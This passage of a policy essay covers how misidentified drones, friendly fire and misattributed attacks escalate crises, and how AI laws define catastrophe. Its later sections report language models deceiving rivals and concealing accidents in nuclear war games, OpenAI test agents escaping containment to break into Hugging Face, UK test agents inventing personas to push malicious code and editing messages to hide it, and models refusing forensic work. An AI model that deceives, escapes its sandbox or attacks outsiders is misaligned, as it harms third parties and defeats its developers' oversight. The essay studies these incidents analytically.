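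The Army's investigation does not support that explanation. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the report under freedom of information law and reconstructed the last minutes before the strike. At 5:30 the crew in the operations centre were watching an American drone finish its flight. A minute later the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south, while the base's most powerful camera was still following the American drone in to land. The militia's drone struck at 5:35. Crew members told investigators that they had noticed two objects and judged them to be birds or too far away to be a concern. They did not say they had mistaken either one for the returning drone. The American drone's landing distracted them, and the militia may have timed its attack to match it. The Army withheld more than half of its 4,500-page report.

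The investigators blamed the crew for failing to assess the object, but much of what The Washington Post describes is poor procedure. An enlisted soldier was in charge of the night shift, when an attack was most likely, and the crew did not feel entitled to make important decisions. They worked 12-hour shifts, and their radars did not show whether an object was a drone. Four months earlier, the Army's headquarters for the Middle East had refused the base a better radar and a weapon that could shoot drones down. None of this explains why the crew did not sound the alarm during those four minutes. About 90 minutes earlier, an intelligence report had warned them of a possible drone attack, and sending people to the shelters would have caused little disruption.

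The United States bombed Iranian and militia targets in Iraq and Syria on 2 February. Iran-backed militias had attacked American bases well over a hundred times since October, and Washington had answered only some of the attacks, with smaller strikes. The three deaths prompted the larger response, as Lin-Greenberg's work on lost crews would suggest. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025), which draws on interviews with American personnel, the strikes reduced drone launches for a time.

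### Cause unknown: the Azerbaijani airliner

On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines jet on its way to Grozny, in southern Russia, was damaged near the city during a Ukrainian drone attack. It crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. Russia's aviation agency at first suggested a bird strike.

President Vladimir Putin gave a different explanation to Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, in October 2025. He said Russian crews had been tracking three Ukrainian drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Putin admits for first time Russia shot down Azerbaijani passenger jet* (2025). He also mentioned a malfunction in the air defences. He said two missiles had exploded about ten metres from the Azerbaijani passenger jet, perhaps because they self-destructed, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian missiles exploded near Azerbaijani plane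 that crashed last year, Putin admits*. In 2026, a joint statement by the two countries' foreign ministries blamed the "unintended activation" of an air-defence system, according to The Insider's *Moscow and Baku announce resolution of conflict over AZAL airliner shot down*.

That would make the crash a machine error, but nobody has published evidence for it. Air defences might also have fired because a crew mistook the airliner for a drone, or because a commander had not told the battery that an airliner was due. Of the three explanations, a malfunction is the most convenient for both governments, much as Trump's guess about a careless Iranian general was convenient in 2019. Kazakhstan's interim report found that "warhead elements" had presumably damaged the aircraft but did not establish where they came from (OC Media's *Kazakhstan's interim report finds 'warhead elements' caused Azerbaijan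 Airlines crash*). Russia closed its criminal case in December 2025 without charging anyone. Kazakhstan's investigation was still open on 1 May 2026, according to Caucasian Knot's *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport has not closed its investigation* (2026).

The crash led to political escalation that lasted most of a year. Azerbaijan suspended flights to several Russian cities, closed Russian cultural centres and accused Moscow of hiding the truth. The dispute had little economic effect, however. Freight traffic between the two countries grew by 13 per cent in the first half of 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In its view, Russia kept quiet and waited for Aliyev to gain what he could from the dispute at home and abroad. Russia eventually agreed to pay compensation, but the amount is secret.

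### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. On the morning of 2 March, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely.

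*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (The Aviationist, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired all three missiles, soon after several Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace. Many people had assumed that the missiles were fired from the ground. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) treats the claim about the lone pilot as still uncorroborated. It also describes an interview on Iranian state television in which three masked pilots, who had an obvious reason to say so, claimed that their own low-level raid on an American base had caused the confusion.

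If a pilot did fire, equipment alone can hardly explain the mistake. Western fighters carry "identification friend or foe", a system that sends a coded signal to another aircraft and checks the reply. A wrong code or a faulty unit can make a friendly aircraft fail the check. The Aviationist notes that Western air forces therefore normally require pilots to look at a target before firing if its identity is in doubt. Unverified videos show an engagement at close range in a clear sky, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, so the pilot could probably have seen what he was shooting at. The F-15E has no sensor to warn its crew of a heat-seeking missile, which may be why one of the jets was flying straight and level when it was hit.

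A similar error followed on 4 December, when an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. Iran had just launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces in the area. The pilot ejected and is in good condition. Slayton (2026) notes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* that the finding is preliminary and that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. Iranian officials had said another American aircraft was responsible before Washington confirmed it, according to Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). The Pentagon has since stopped using the term "friendly fire".

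Neither incident caused a dispute between allies. CENTCOM blamed Kuwait's forces and thanked them in the same statement. If a Kuwaiti pilot had shot down three jets belonging to a hostile neighbour, the two states might have gone to war.

### Do crews trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. The five cases do not show that either tendency is the usual problem. Petrov was right to doubt his computer, the crew of the Vincennes were wrong to disregard their recordings, and the operator in Tehran believed a display that he should have checked.

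Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested how readily future officers follow a machine. The director of a compulsory course at the US Military Academy at West Point invited 529 cadets to take an online survey, and 236 completed it in May 2025. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft with only ten or seven seconds for each, and with parts of the picture obscured. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers varied three things at random:

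- whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst;
- whether the adviser had been through extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it;
- whether the advice was correct.

Some rounds gave no advice, for comparison. To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues counted how often people switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice in the five easier rounds, where they could have checked the picture. The public did this in 9 per cent of trials (143 of 1,592) and the cadets in 3.9 per cent (20 of 516). The trial totals include rounds in which the algorithm was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, knowledge of AI and practice scores, the estimates rose to about 18 per cent for the public and 8 per cent for the cadets.

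The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in training, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human. The public hardly distinguished between any of the advisers. Asked separately, the cadets tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than people, while the public tended to agree.

The finding on algorithm aversion is less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice from the algorithm in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. The researchers say they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets in five rounds, with an algorithm advising in 44 per cent of them, would produce about 519 trials, and the paper's total is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet.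 Cadets scored 77 per cent in practice, so many of those who "rejected" correct advice had probably already given the same answer.

The experiment also cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets had volunteered, and they took the test three years later than the public, after chatbots had become common. They had not been awake all night, and no lives depended on their answers. The experiment could not detect errors of omission either, the kind most relevant to Tower 22, where the radar showed an object but did not mark it as a threat. Still, the result counts against the assumption that soldiers will do whatever a machine recommends.

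### Why drones endanger other aircraft

Cheap drones make misidentification more likely partly because they are hard to see. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Iranian-made drones cruise at around 1,000 feet and drop below 100 feet near a threat. The curve of the earth hides low-flying aircraft from distant radars. A radar can see an aircraft from at most about 4.12 × (√a + √h) kilometres away, where a and h are the heights of the antenna and the aircraft in metres. With the antenna at 10 metres, a drone at 1,000 feet comes into view about 85 kilometres away, but one at 100 feet only about 36. At 180 kilometres an hour, the warning falls from 28 minutes to 12, and hills or buildings shorten it further.

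Slow drones also look like ordinary objects. On the night of 13 April 2024 American pilots helped defend Israel against more than 200 Iranian drones and missiles, and saw about 20 targets at a time on their screens. A Shahed drone flies at roughly the speed of a fast car, so each pilot checked a moving map for roads and looked for headlights through an optical sensor before firing. The jets used up their missiles within 20 minutes. British pilots could set the speed filter on their older radars to zero, but then the radar picked up everything that moved, as American radars did after the balloon crisis of 2023. Checking for roads and headlights worked over an empty desert but would be much harder over Poland.

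Measures that protect friendly aircraft can leave gaps in air defences. The ground-based interceptor at al-Tanf, an American base in Syria near Tower 22, would not fire if it detected a friendly transponder nearby, so American fighters had to stay more than ten miles away. An attacker could exploit that rule by flying in while friendly aircraft were close. Relaxing the rule to close that gap raises the risk of hitting friendly pilots.

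The larger danger to airliners comes from what a crew expects to see. Suppose that 90 per cent of attack drones produce a suspicious radar track, but so does one airliner in 1,000, perhaps because of a faulty transponder or a poorly aligned radar. On a quiet night, when one aircraft in 100,000 is hostile, a suspicious track has less than a 1 per cent chance of coming from a drone (0.9 × 0.00001 ÷ (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999)). During a raid in which half the aircraft are hostile, the chance is 99.9 per cent. A sensible crew would hold fire in the first case and shoot in the second, even if the track came from the same airliner on the same radar.

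Frequent raids turn that small risk into a likely accident. If 20 airliners pass the battery during each raid, the expected number shot down is 20 × 0.001, or 0.02 per raid. With one raid a year, a country could expect such an accident about once in 50 years. With 50 raids a year, it could expect an average of one a year, and the chance of at least one in any given year would be about 63 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real crews shoot down airliners less often, since drone raids on Russia and Ukraine have been far more common than attacks on airliners. One reason is that Ukraine has kept its airspace closed to civilian flights since 2022, and Russia repeatedly shuts airports during raids.

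Closing the airspace is the most reliable way to protect airliners from being shot down by mistake. Iran could have done it for a single night in January 2020 at little cost. A country that expects drones every week would have to close its airports every week, and each closure costs airlines money and strands passengers even if no drone comes near the runway.

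## AI models in simulated crises and in real incidents

A badly aligned radar can mislead an air-defence crew about one aircraft, but a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, could affect a whole crisis if officials ask it what a rival's move means and how to respond. A model that works through long tasks on its own might also cause an incident. Researchers have studied the first possibility by having models play the leaders of hostile states. Most of the evidence on the second comes from July 2026, when models undergoing security tests attacked companies and people unconnected to the tests.

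### Language models as heads of state

Later simulations build on a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. In each run, a single model played eight countries through a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing each day from 27 actions ranging from negotiations to nuclear attack. All five models were prone to sudden escalation, according to Elbaum and Panter's summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). The model that escalated most was a version of GPT-4 without the usual final stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind people prefer.

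In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as leaders of two nuclear powers, and each model could deceive its opponent. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. The two states, Alpha and Beta, loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has more nuclear warheads (1,944 to 347), and Beta has a much larger army (140 divisions to 16).

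In each turn, a model assessed its rival and forecast the rival's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match. Both sides chose at the same time. The side that took the stronger action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Payne used seven scenarios:

| Scenario | What was at stake | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
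| Alliance test | Allies will defect if the leader backs down | None |
| Power transition, Alpha rising | A rising power challenges a declining one | None |
| Power transition, Beta rising | The same contest with the roles reversed | None |
| Resource race | Whoever holds more territory at the end wins all the rare-earth deposits | 15 turns |
| First-strike fear | The rival may be about to launch a nuclear attack | 15 turns |
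| Regime survival | The rival wants to overthrow the government | 20 turns |
| Standoff | Both sides have massed forces around a vital territory, as in Cold War Berlin | 12 turns |

The games without a deadline could last up to 40 turns. The actions formed a 30-step ladder, which Payne adapted from Herman Kahn's 44-rung ladder. Eight steps were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one was a return to the starting positions. Eleven were non-nuclear, from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, and ten were nuclear. Payne scored the steps from −95 to 1,000 but gave the models only verbal descriptions.

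### What the 95 per cent measures

The best-known result is that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", in the words of AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary that criticises the attention such studies receive. The figure is the share of games, not decisions, in which at least one side made a move that scored 450 or more, the level at which Payne's ladder reaches a limited nuclear strike. This happened in 20 of the 21 games. In the other, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

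Counting moves gives a very different impression. Payne's appendix lists 28 moves at 450 or above before a game's final turn. Even if both sides had also made such a move on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of about 650 moves, or 11 per cent.

The 95 per cent figure may also overstate how many games included a nuclear strike. Two of the steps above 450 are threats to attack cities, and Payne mentions three times when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The counts also include moves that the game's accident rule had made more severe. Payne reports a separate figure of 95 per cent for games in which both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear attack occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because of accidents.

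The averages also don't show how much the deadline mattered. GPT-5.2 lost all four open-ended games against the other models, usually because it held back while its rival advanced. With a deadline, it won six of its eight games and made a move at 450 or above in every one. In a safety test that used only the open-ended games, it would have ranked as the most restrained of the three models.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Payne finds this alarming, but the rules of his games partly explain it. A side that conceded while its rival kept pressing lost territory, and the two sides could not end a game by agreement. By contrast, in most of the real incidents described earlier, leaders could stop and tell their own public that they had won.

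### Accidents that nobody admitted

Every nuclear move in the game, from an announcement upward, carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, depending on how high the model itself had rated the risk of miscalculation. An accident raised the move by one to three steps, so a model that chose to threaten a nuclear strike could end up carrying one out. The model was told that the change was accidental, but its rival saw only the resulting move.

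Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns. Payne's instructions prompted the players to consider telling their rivals, but none did. The rivals took the accidents for deliberate acts. After an accident on Claude's side, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias". After another, Gemini concluded that Claude was "willing to shatter international norms". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character when circumstances would explain it better.

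The rivals had some reason to conclude that the accidents were deliberate. No nuclear move had more than a 15 per cent chance of an accident, so a player who assumed that every move was deliberate would usually have been right. Claude also regularly went further than it had announced, which made a real accident look like another deception. The side that had the accident could have told its rival, but it kept quiet. In one game Gemini decided to exploit its own accident, writing that it would "leverage this 'madman' perception" to keep the territory it had gained.

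Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks began as smaller moves. In a regime-survival game, GPT-5.2 was losing to Gemini with one turn left before the deadline. It chose several nuclear strikes on troops in the disputed territory, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident turned the move into an attack on the rival's capital and cities. That accident was possible only because the model had already decided to use nuclear weapons.

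Governments do sometimes admit mistakes. Ukraine apologised on the same day for the drone that crashed in Lithuania in October 2026. But Lithuania was a friend, so Ukraine risked little by admitting it. Payne's players were all enemies, and leaders have more to lose by admitting a mistake to an enemy, who may not believe them or may take it for weakness.

### Were the models following a script?

Payne raises the objection that the models may have imitated the Cold War instead of reasoning about the crisis in front of them, and gives three answers. First, a recognisable setting lets models draw on what they have learned about strategy. Second, every model played both Alpha and Beta, and behaved much the same in either role. Most importantly, the three models behaved very differently after reading the same descriptions, so the descriptions cannot have determined what they did.

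The last answer is only partly convincing. If the scenarios pushed all three models in the same direction, comparing the models would not reveal it, and some scenarios were strongly worded. The first-strike scenario told each model that success required "decisive nuclear action". The regime-survival scenario mentioned the taboo on nuclear weapons but added that "all options must be considered". No people played Payne's game, so it cannot show that models are more likely than humans to use nuclear weapons. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with humans in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, they found that the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and easily swayed by how the researchers described the scenario.

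The wording can also make a model less likely to escalate. Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, repeated one of Rivera's scenarios with Mistral-7B, a small, freely available model. They ran each version of the game ten times and scored every action, from −2 for steps such as peace negotiations to 60 for nuclear escalation. The table gives the average score per country.

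| Change to the game | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| An instruction to weigh goals against a rival's possible reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Much less randomness in the model's choice of words | 3.33 | 48% |
| An instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The original game produced about six nuclear actions in ten runs, and the version with an instruction to think about de-escalation produced none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature, because anyone can make such changes without technical skill. The result is also worrying, because if a short instruction can make a model calmer, another can presumably make it more aggressive, and an official who writes in alarm during a crisis may do this by accident.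 The official gets the same advice whether the model is reasoning or following a script, so the difference matters little to them.

Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether the calmer countries still achieved their aims. GPT-5.2's record in the open-ended games suggests that restraint can be a disadvantage when a rival learns to exploit it. A government can also adjust its own model but not the instructions a rival gives to another.

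### Are people the likelier danger?

AI Frontiers objects on different grounds, arguing that no leader will let a machine decide on a nuclear launch and that political leaders rarely doubt their own judgement enough to follow a machine's advice instead. A US law for the 2025 financial year calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a similar principle in late 2024. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests by the Chinese military found none for nuclear decision-making.

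According to the commentary, the greater danger is AI's effect on human decisions. Governments that fear falling permanently behind in AI may race one another and feel less secure as a result. Forged images and overconfidence in new weapons may lead them to misjudge an enemy, and AI Frontiers notes that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images. New missiles that steer around defences may also leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide, down from 15 to 30.

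Payne would accept much of this. He writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He worries about models that select targets, assess escalation or help officials communicate in a crisis, and about people who assume that a model restrained in one test will be restrained in the next. The two positions therefore differ mainly over how much a model's advice matters, and there is little evidence on that. The West Point cadets who identified aircraft with a machine's help seldom switched to a wrong answer on its advice, but they could check the picture themselves. A president has no comparable way to check whether a rival meant to send 19 drones across a border.

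The accidents in Payne's study are the closest these simulations come to that situation, and they support AI Frontiers' emphasis on miscalculation as much as they support Payne's own warning. The models he tested are also getting old. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 by July 2026, and Payne expected newer versions to behave differently.

### Agents that attacked outsiders

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools, without a person approving each step. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations around the world, and that a few of the break-ins had succeeded. The company estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a few important decisions. It had high confidence that the hackers worked for the Chinese state, though it published little that outsiders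 could check. If Anthropic was right, it was correct to blame China, because people chose the targets and wanted the result.

Nobody intended the break-in at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had entered part of its systems and reached internal data and credentials. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agent's actions and reported the matter to law enforcement, but it did not know which model the agent used. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said the agent had run on OpenAI models, one of them a research prototype. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for an internal test of hacking ability, and during the test they got out of their closed environment and searched for the answers.

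| July 2026 | What happened | What the public knew about the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | An AI agent of unknown origin |
| 18–19 | OpenAI employees saw signs that an agent had escaped | The same |
| 21 | OpenAI admitted responsibility | OpenAI's models, during a test |

These dates come from Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, which takes the dates of OpenAI's discovery from Reuters. OpenAI says its security team found the activity internally. Both accounts can be true if the team started looking after Hugging Face's announcement. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, said it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. OpenAI later found that the models had also got into four accounts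 on four other services.

A second case began later the same month. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It had deliberately left the agents connected to the internet and switched off their developers' filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so Mythos 5's actions must have occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent.

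In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used software project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, and could not say when the agent understood that the people were real. In some runs, faulty instructions had made the task look impossible within the intended limits, but in others the agent behaved the same way even though it had everything it needed. In October, AISI published a follow-up that examines why Mythos 5 attacked the project. Most runs of the exercise went as planned, and AISI stresses that the conditions did not resemble ordinary use. The incident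 therefore reveals less about the agents people use every day than about government and company laboratories, where such tests are common.

### Could a state get the blame?

No published account of these incidents describes anyone blaming a government for something an AI agent did on its own, though private accusations might not have become public. For five days, Hugging Face and its readers knew that an agent had broken in but not whose it was, and nobody appears to have blamed a country.

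Later victims may be less cautious, because the agents' actions resembled state espionage. OpenAI's agent gathered credentials over a weekend, and Forlini reports that every destructive command it issued to Hugging Face's cloud services was only a rehearsal. A patient spy might be just as careful. The agent in the British test behaved much like whoever tampered with XZ Utils, a widely used software package, between 2021 and 2024. That person, using a false name, spent more than two years winning the maintainer's trust, while other apparently invented users pressed him to hand over control. Many security researchers suspected a state, but nobody has publicly identified the culprit.

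Identifying the model would not prove who carried out the attack. When Hugging Face tried to study the attack with Anthropic's models, they refused much of the work because of their safety rules, so it used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own computers. An investigator who found that model in the records of another break-in would learn very little about who was running it, just as the wreck of a Ukrainian drone does not prove that Ukraine launched it. The refusals also make attribution harder, because they slow down the victims and not the attackers.

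The British case shows a subtler mistake, which is to trace an attack correctly but misjudge the intent behind it. AISI is part of the British government, so anyone who had traced the attack on the software project to a British government computer would have been right about the source, but wrong to assume that British officials had ordered it. If a Chinese state laboratory ran the same test and its agent attacked an American power company, Washington could identify the source perfectly and still mistake an accident for an act of policy. The dispute would then be about intent, as it was over Galați.

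On 21 July, the day OpenAI came forward about the incident, the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran an exercise on AI-enabled cyber threats for members of two committees of the US House of Representatives, including the one on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. CSIS's *Red Kraken* presents the OpenAI incident and a speech by Xi Jinping as signs of a new age of cyber strategy. An American company's accident thus became part of the case for preparing against China, though CSIS did not suggest that China had caused it.

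AI agents acting on their own could lead a government to make a false accusation even if they cause only a small share of intrusions. Suppose they cause 2 per cent of the intrusions that look like a state's work, and a government blames a rival state for 20 such intrusions a year. The chance of at least one false accusation in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. If the share rises to 5 per cent, the chance is about 64 per cent. These figures are invented, and investigators would catch some of the mistakes, but a government that makes many accusations needs very reliable attribution to avoid a false one.

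The organisation that launched an agent is usually the best source of evidence about what happened, because it can keep a record of everything the agent did. AISI's agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, but the first alert came on the 28th. AISI stopped its tests within an hour of that alert, and it told GitHub, the website where the attack took place, before publishing its report. Such a record helps only if the operator looks at it and is willing to share it, and a military laboratory that lost control of an agent would have strong reasons to say nothing.

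### Officials who do not know whom to fight

RAND tested how American decision-makers might behave before they have such an answer. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, played the president's most senior national security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

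The players' preferred response in the first turn depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspect | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to stop China acting elsewhere, for example around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, ideally with China in it |
| A runaway AI | Work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading |

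The players saw these as incompatible, because a government that had begun to mobilise around Taiwan could hardly ask Beijing for urgent help with its networks the following week. Not knowing whether more attacks would follow also inclined them to act sooner and more aggressively, when it should have made them wait. This was a failure of crisis stability, even though neither country had attacked the other.

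Some measures were useful no matter who was responsible. The players wanted to strengthen the defences of essential services and military communications, cut off data centres that the attackers might have taken over, and disable dangerous robots. NATO likewise shoots down stray drones no matter who is responsible for them.

The exercise is limited as evidence of what officials would do. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players suspected each culprit, so their results cannot be used to estimate how often a real government would blame the wrong one. The players learned the truth after a week whatever they had recommended, and they never faced the consequences of a mistaken attack on China. An attack that killed 26 people would also bring far more pressure to respond than the theft of data from Hugging Face, where nobody was hurt and the culprit confessed.

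The players asked for a faster way to trace an AI agent to its owner and to tell an accident from an attack. They also wanted a private line to Beijing for discussing runaway AI. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. The country responsible can use such a line to explain an incident only if it knows that the agent is its own. In July, according to Reuters, OpenAI's staff first saw signs of the escape five days after the intrusion had ended.

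## What AI risk frameworks and laws count as a catastrophe

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, probably did not oblige OpenAI to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because nobody was hurt. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and nearly all of these involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get round its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that deceives only outsiders does not qualify, even if they mistake it for a foreign spy.

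Definitions like these influence which dangers developers study, test for and report. A war that began with a stray drone or a wrongly blamed cyberattack would kill people through the decisions of several governments, and a definition written with pandemics or runaway machines in mind may leave it out. Four questions help to show whether it does:

- Is there a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage?
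- Does harm count if people cause it in response to what an AI system did?
- Do the rules apply to military use?
- Do they name misattribution as a risk?

### California and New York

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It covers "frontier models", which developers train with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The text, available in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. An earlier draft set the number at more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The model must also do at least one of three things:

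- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Suppose an AI agent acting alone shuts down a country's power grid, the government blames a rival, and the two countries exchange missiles, killing 500 people. The law might cover this, because the agent carried out a cyberattack and a model can contribute to deaths without being their only cause. The developer could still argue that the missiles were a separate incident or that nobody could have foreseen them. Now suppose a person shuts down the grid, and a chatbot wrongly blames the rival when an official asks who did it, leading to the same missile exchange and 500 deaths. The model only answered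 a question from an official who was free to ignore the answer. That is not one of the three things on the law's list, so the risk would not count as catastrophic however many people died.

If the official worked for the federal government, a second exclusion would probably apply, because SB 53 leaves out risks from the federal government's lawful activity. The exclusion covers most of what the American armed forces and intelligence agencies might do with a model, and California had little power to regulate them anyway.

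New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, including the federal exclusion. An earlier New York version counted harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That wording would have excluded nearly all escalation, because a war can be foreseeable but is almost never the probable consequence of one incident.

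The two states differ more on reporting. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California but 72 hours to report one to New York, and 24 hours in either state if people are in imminent danger. The reports are exempt from public-records laws. State officials may pass them to other authorities, but neither law requires a developer to tell the victim of an intrusion that its agent was responsible. A foreign government might therefore accuse a rival without ever hearing that a company in San Francisco had already explained the incident to a state office.

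Illinois has also enacted a law of this kind. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The European Union

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines systemic risk under the EU's AI Act to include actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. The risk must come from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and be able to spread widely. The drones that strayed into Latvia would not qualify, since nothing suggests that they ran on such a model, but a model that misled several governments during a crisis could.

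The Act's definition of a serious incident is broader still. It includes any malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to a single death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The word "indirectly" could cover harm that a malfunction causes by influencing someone's decision, as when a soldier fires on an airliner because a machine has mislabelled it. But the definition does not include diplomatic or political damage, so a malfunction that only caused two countries to break off relations would not count.

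That soldier would fall outside the Act in any case. According to the copy in AGORA, it does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* gives the legislators' reason, which was that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in defence. A writer for Verfassungsblog, a German website on constitutional law, points out that national security, which the Act excludes, is hard to separate in practice from public security, which it covers. A system that spots drones for both an airport and an air force is not used exclusively for defence, so the Act would probably apply to it.

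Developers can sign a more detailed code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, gives examples such as major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes, and says that signatories must write scenarios showing how each risk they identify could develop.

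A developer could therefore write a scenario in which its agent breaks into a foreign ministry and the ministry blames a neighbour, but nothing requires it to consider that scenario. Of the four risks that developers must assess, manipulation is the closest, and it might include fabricated recordings like those that circulated in India and Pakistan in May 2025. This part of the code, the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), applies to providers of models, not providers of AI systems. The provider of a commercial model would therefore presumably keep its duties even if an army also used the model.

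### Developers' frameworks and the international report

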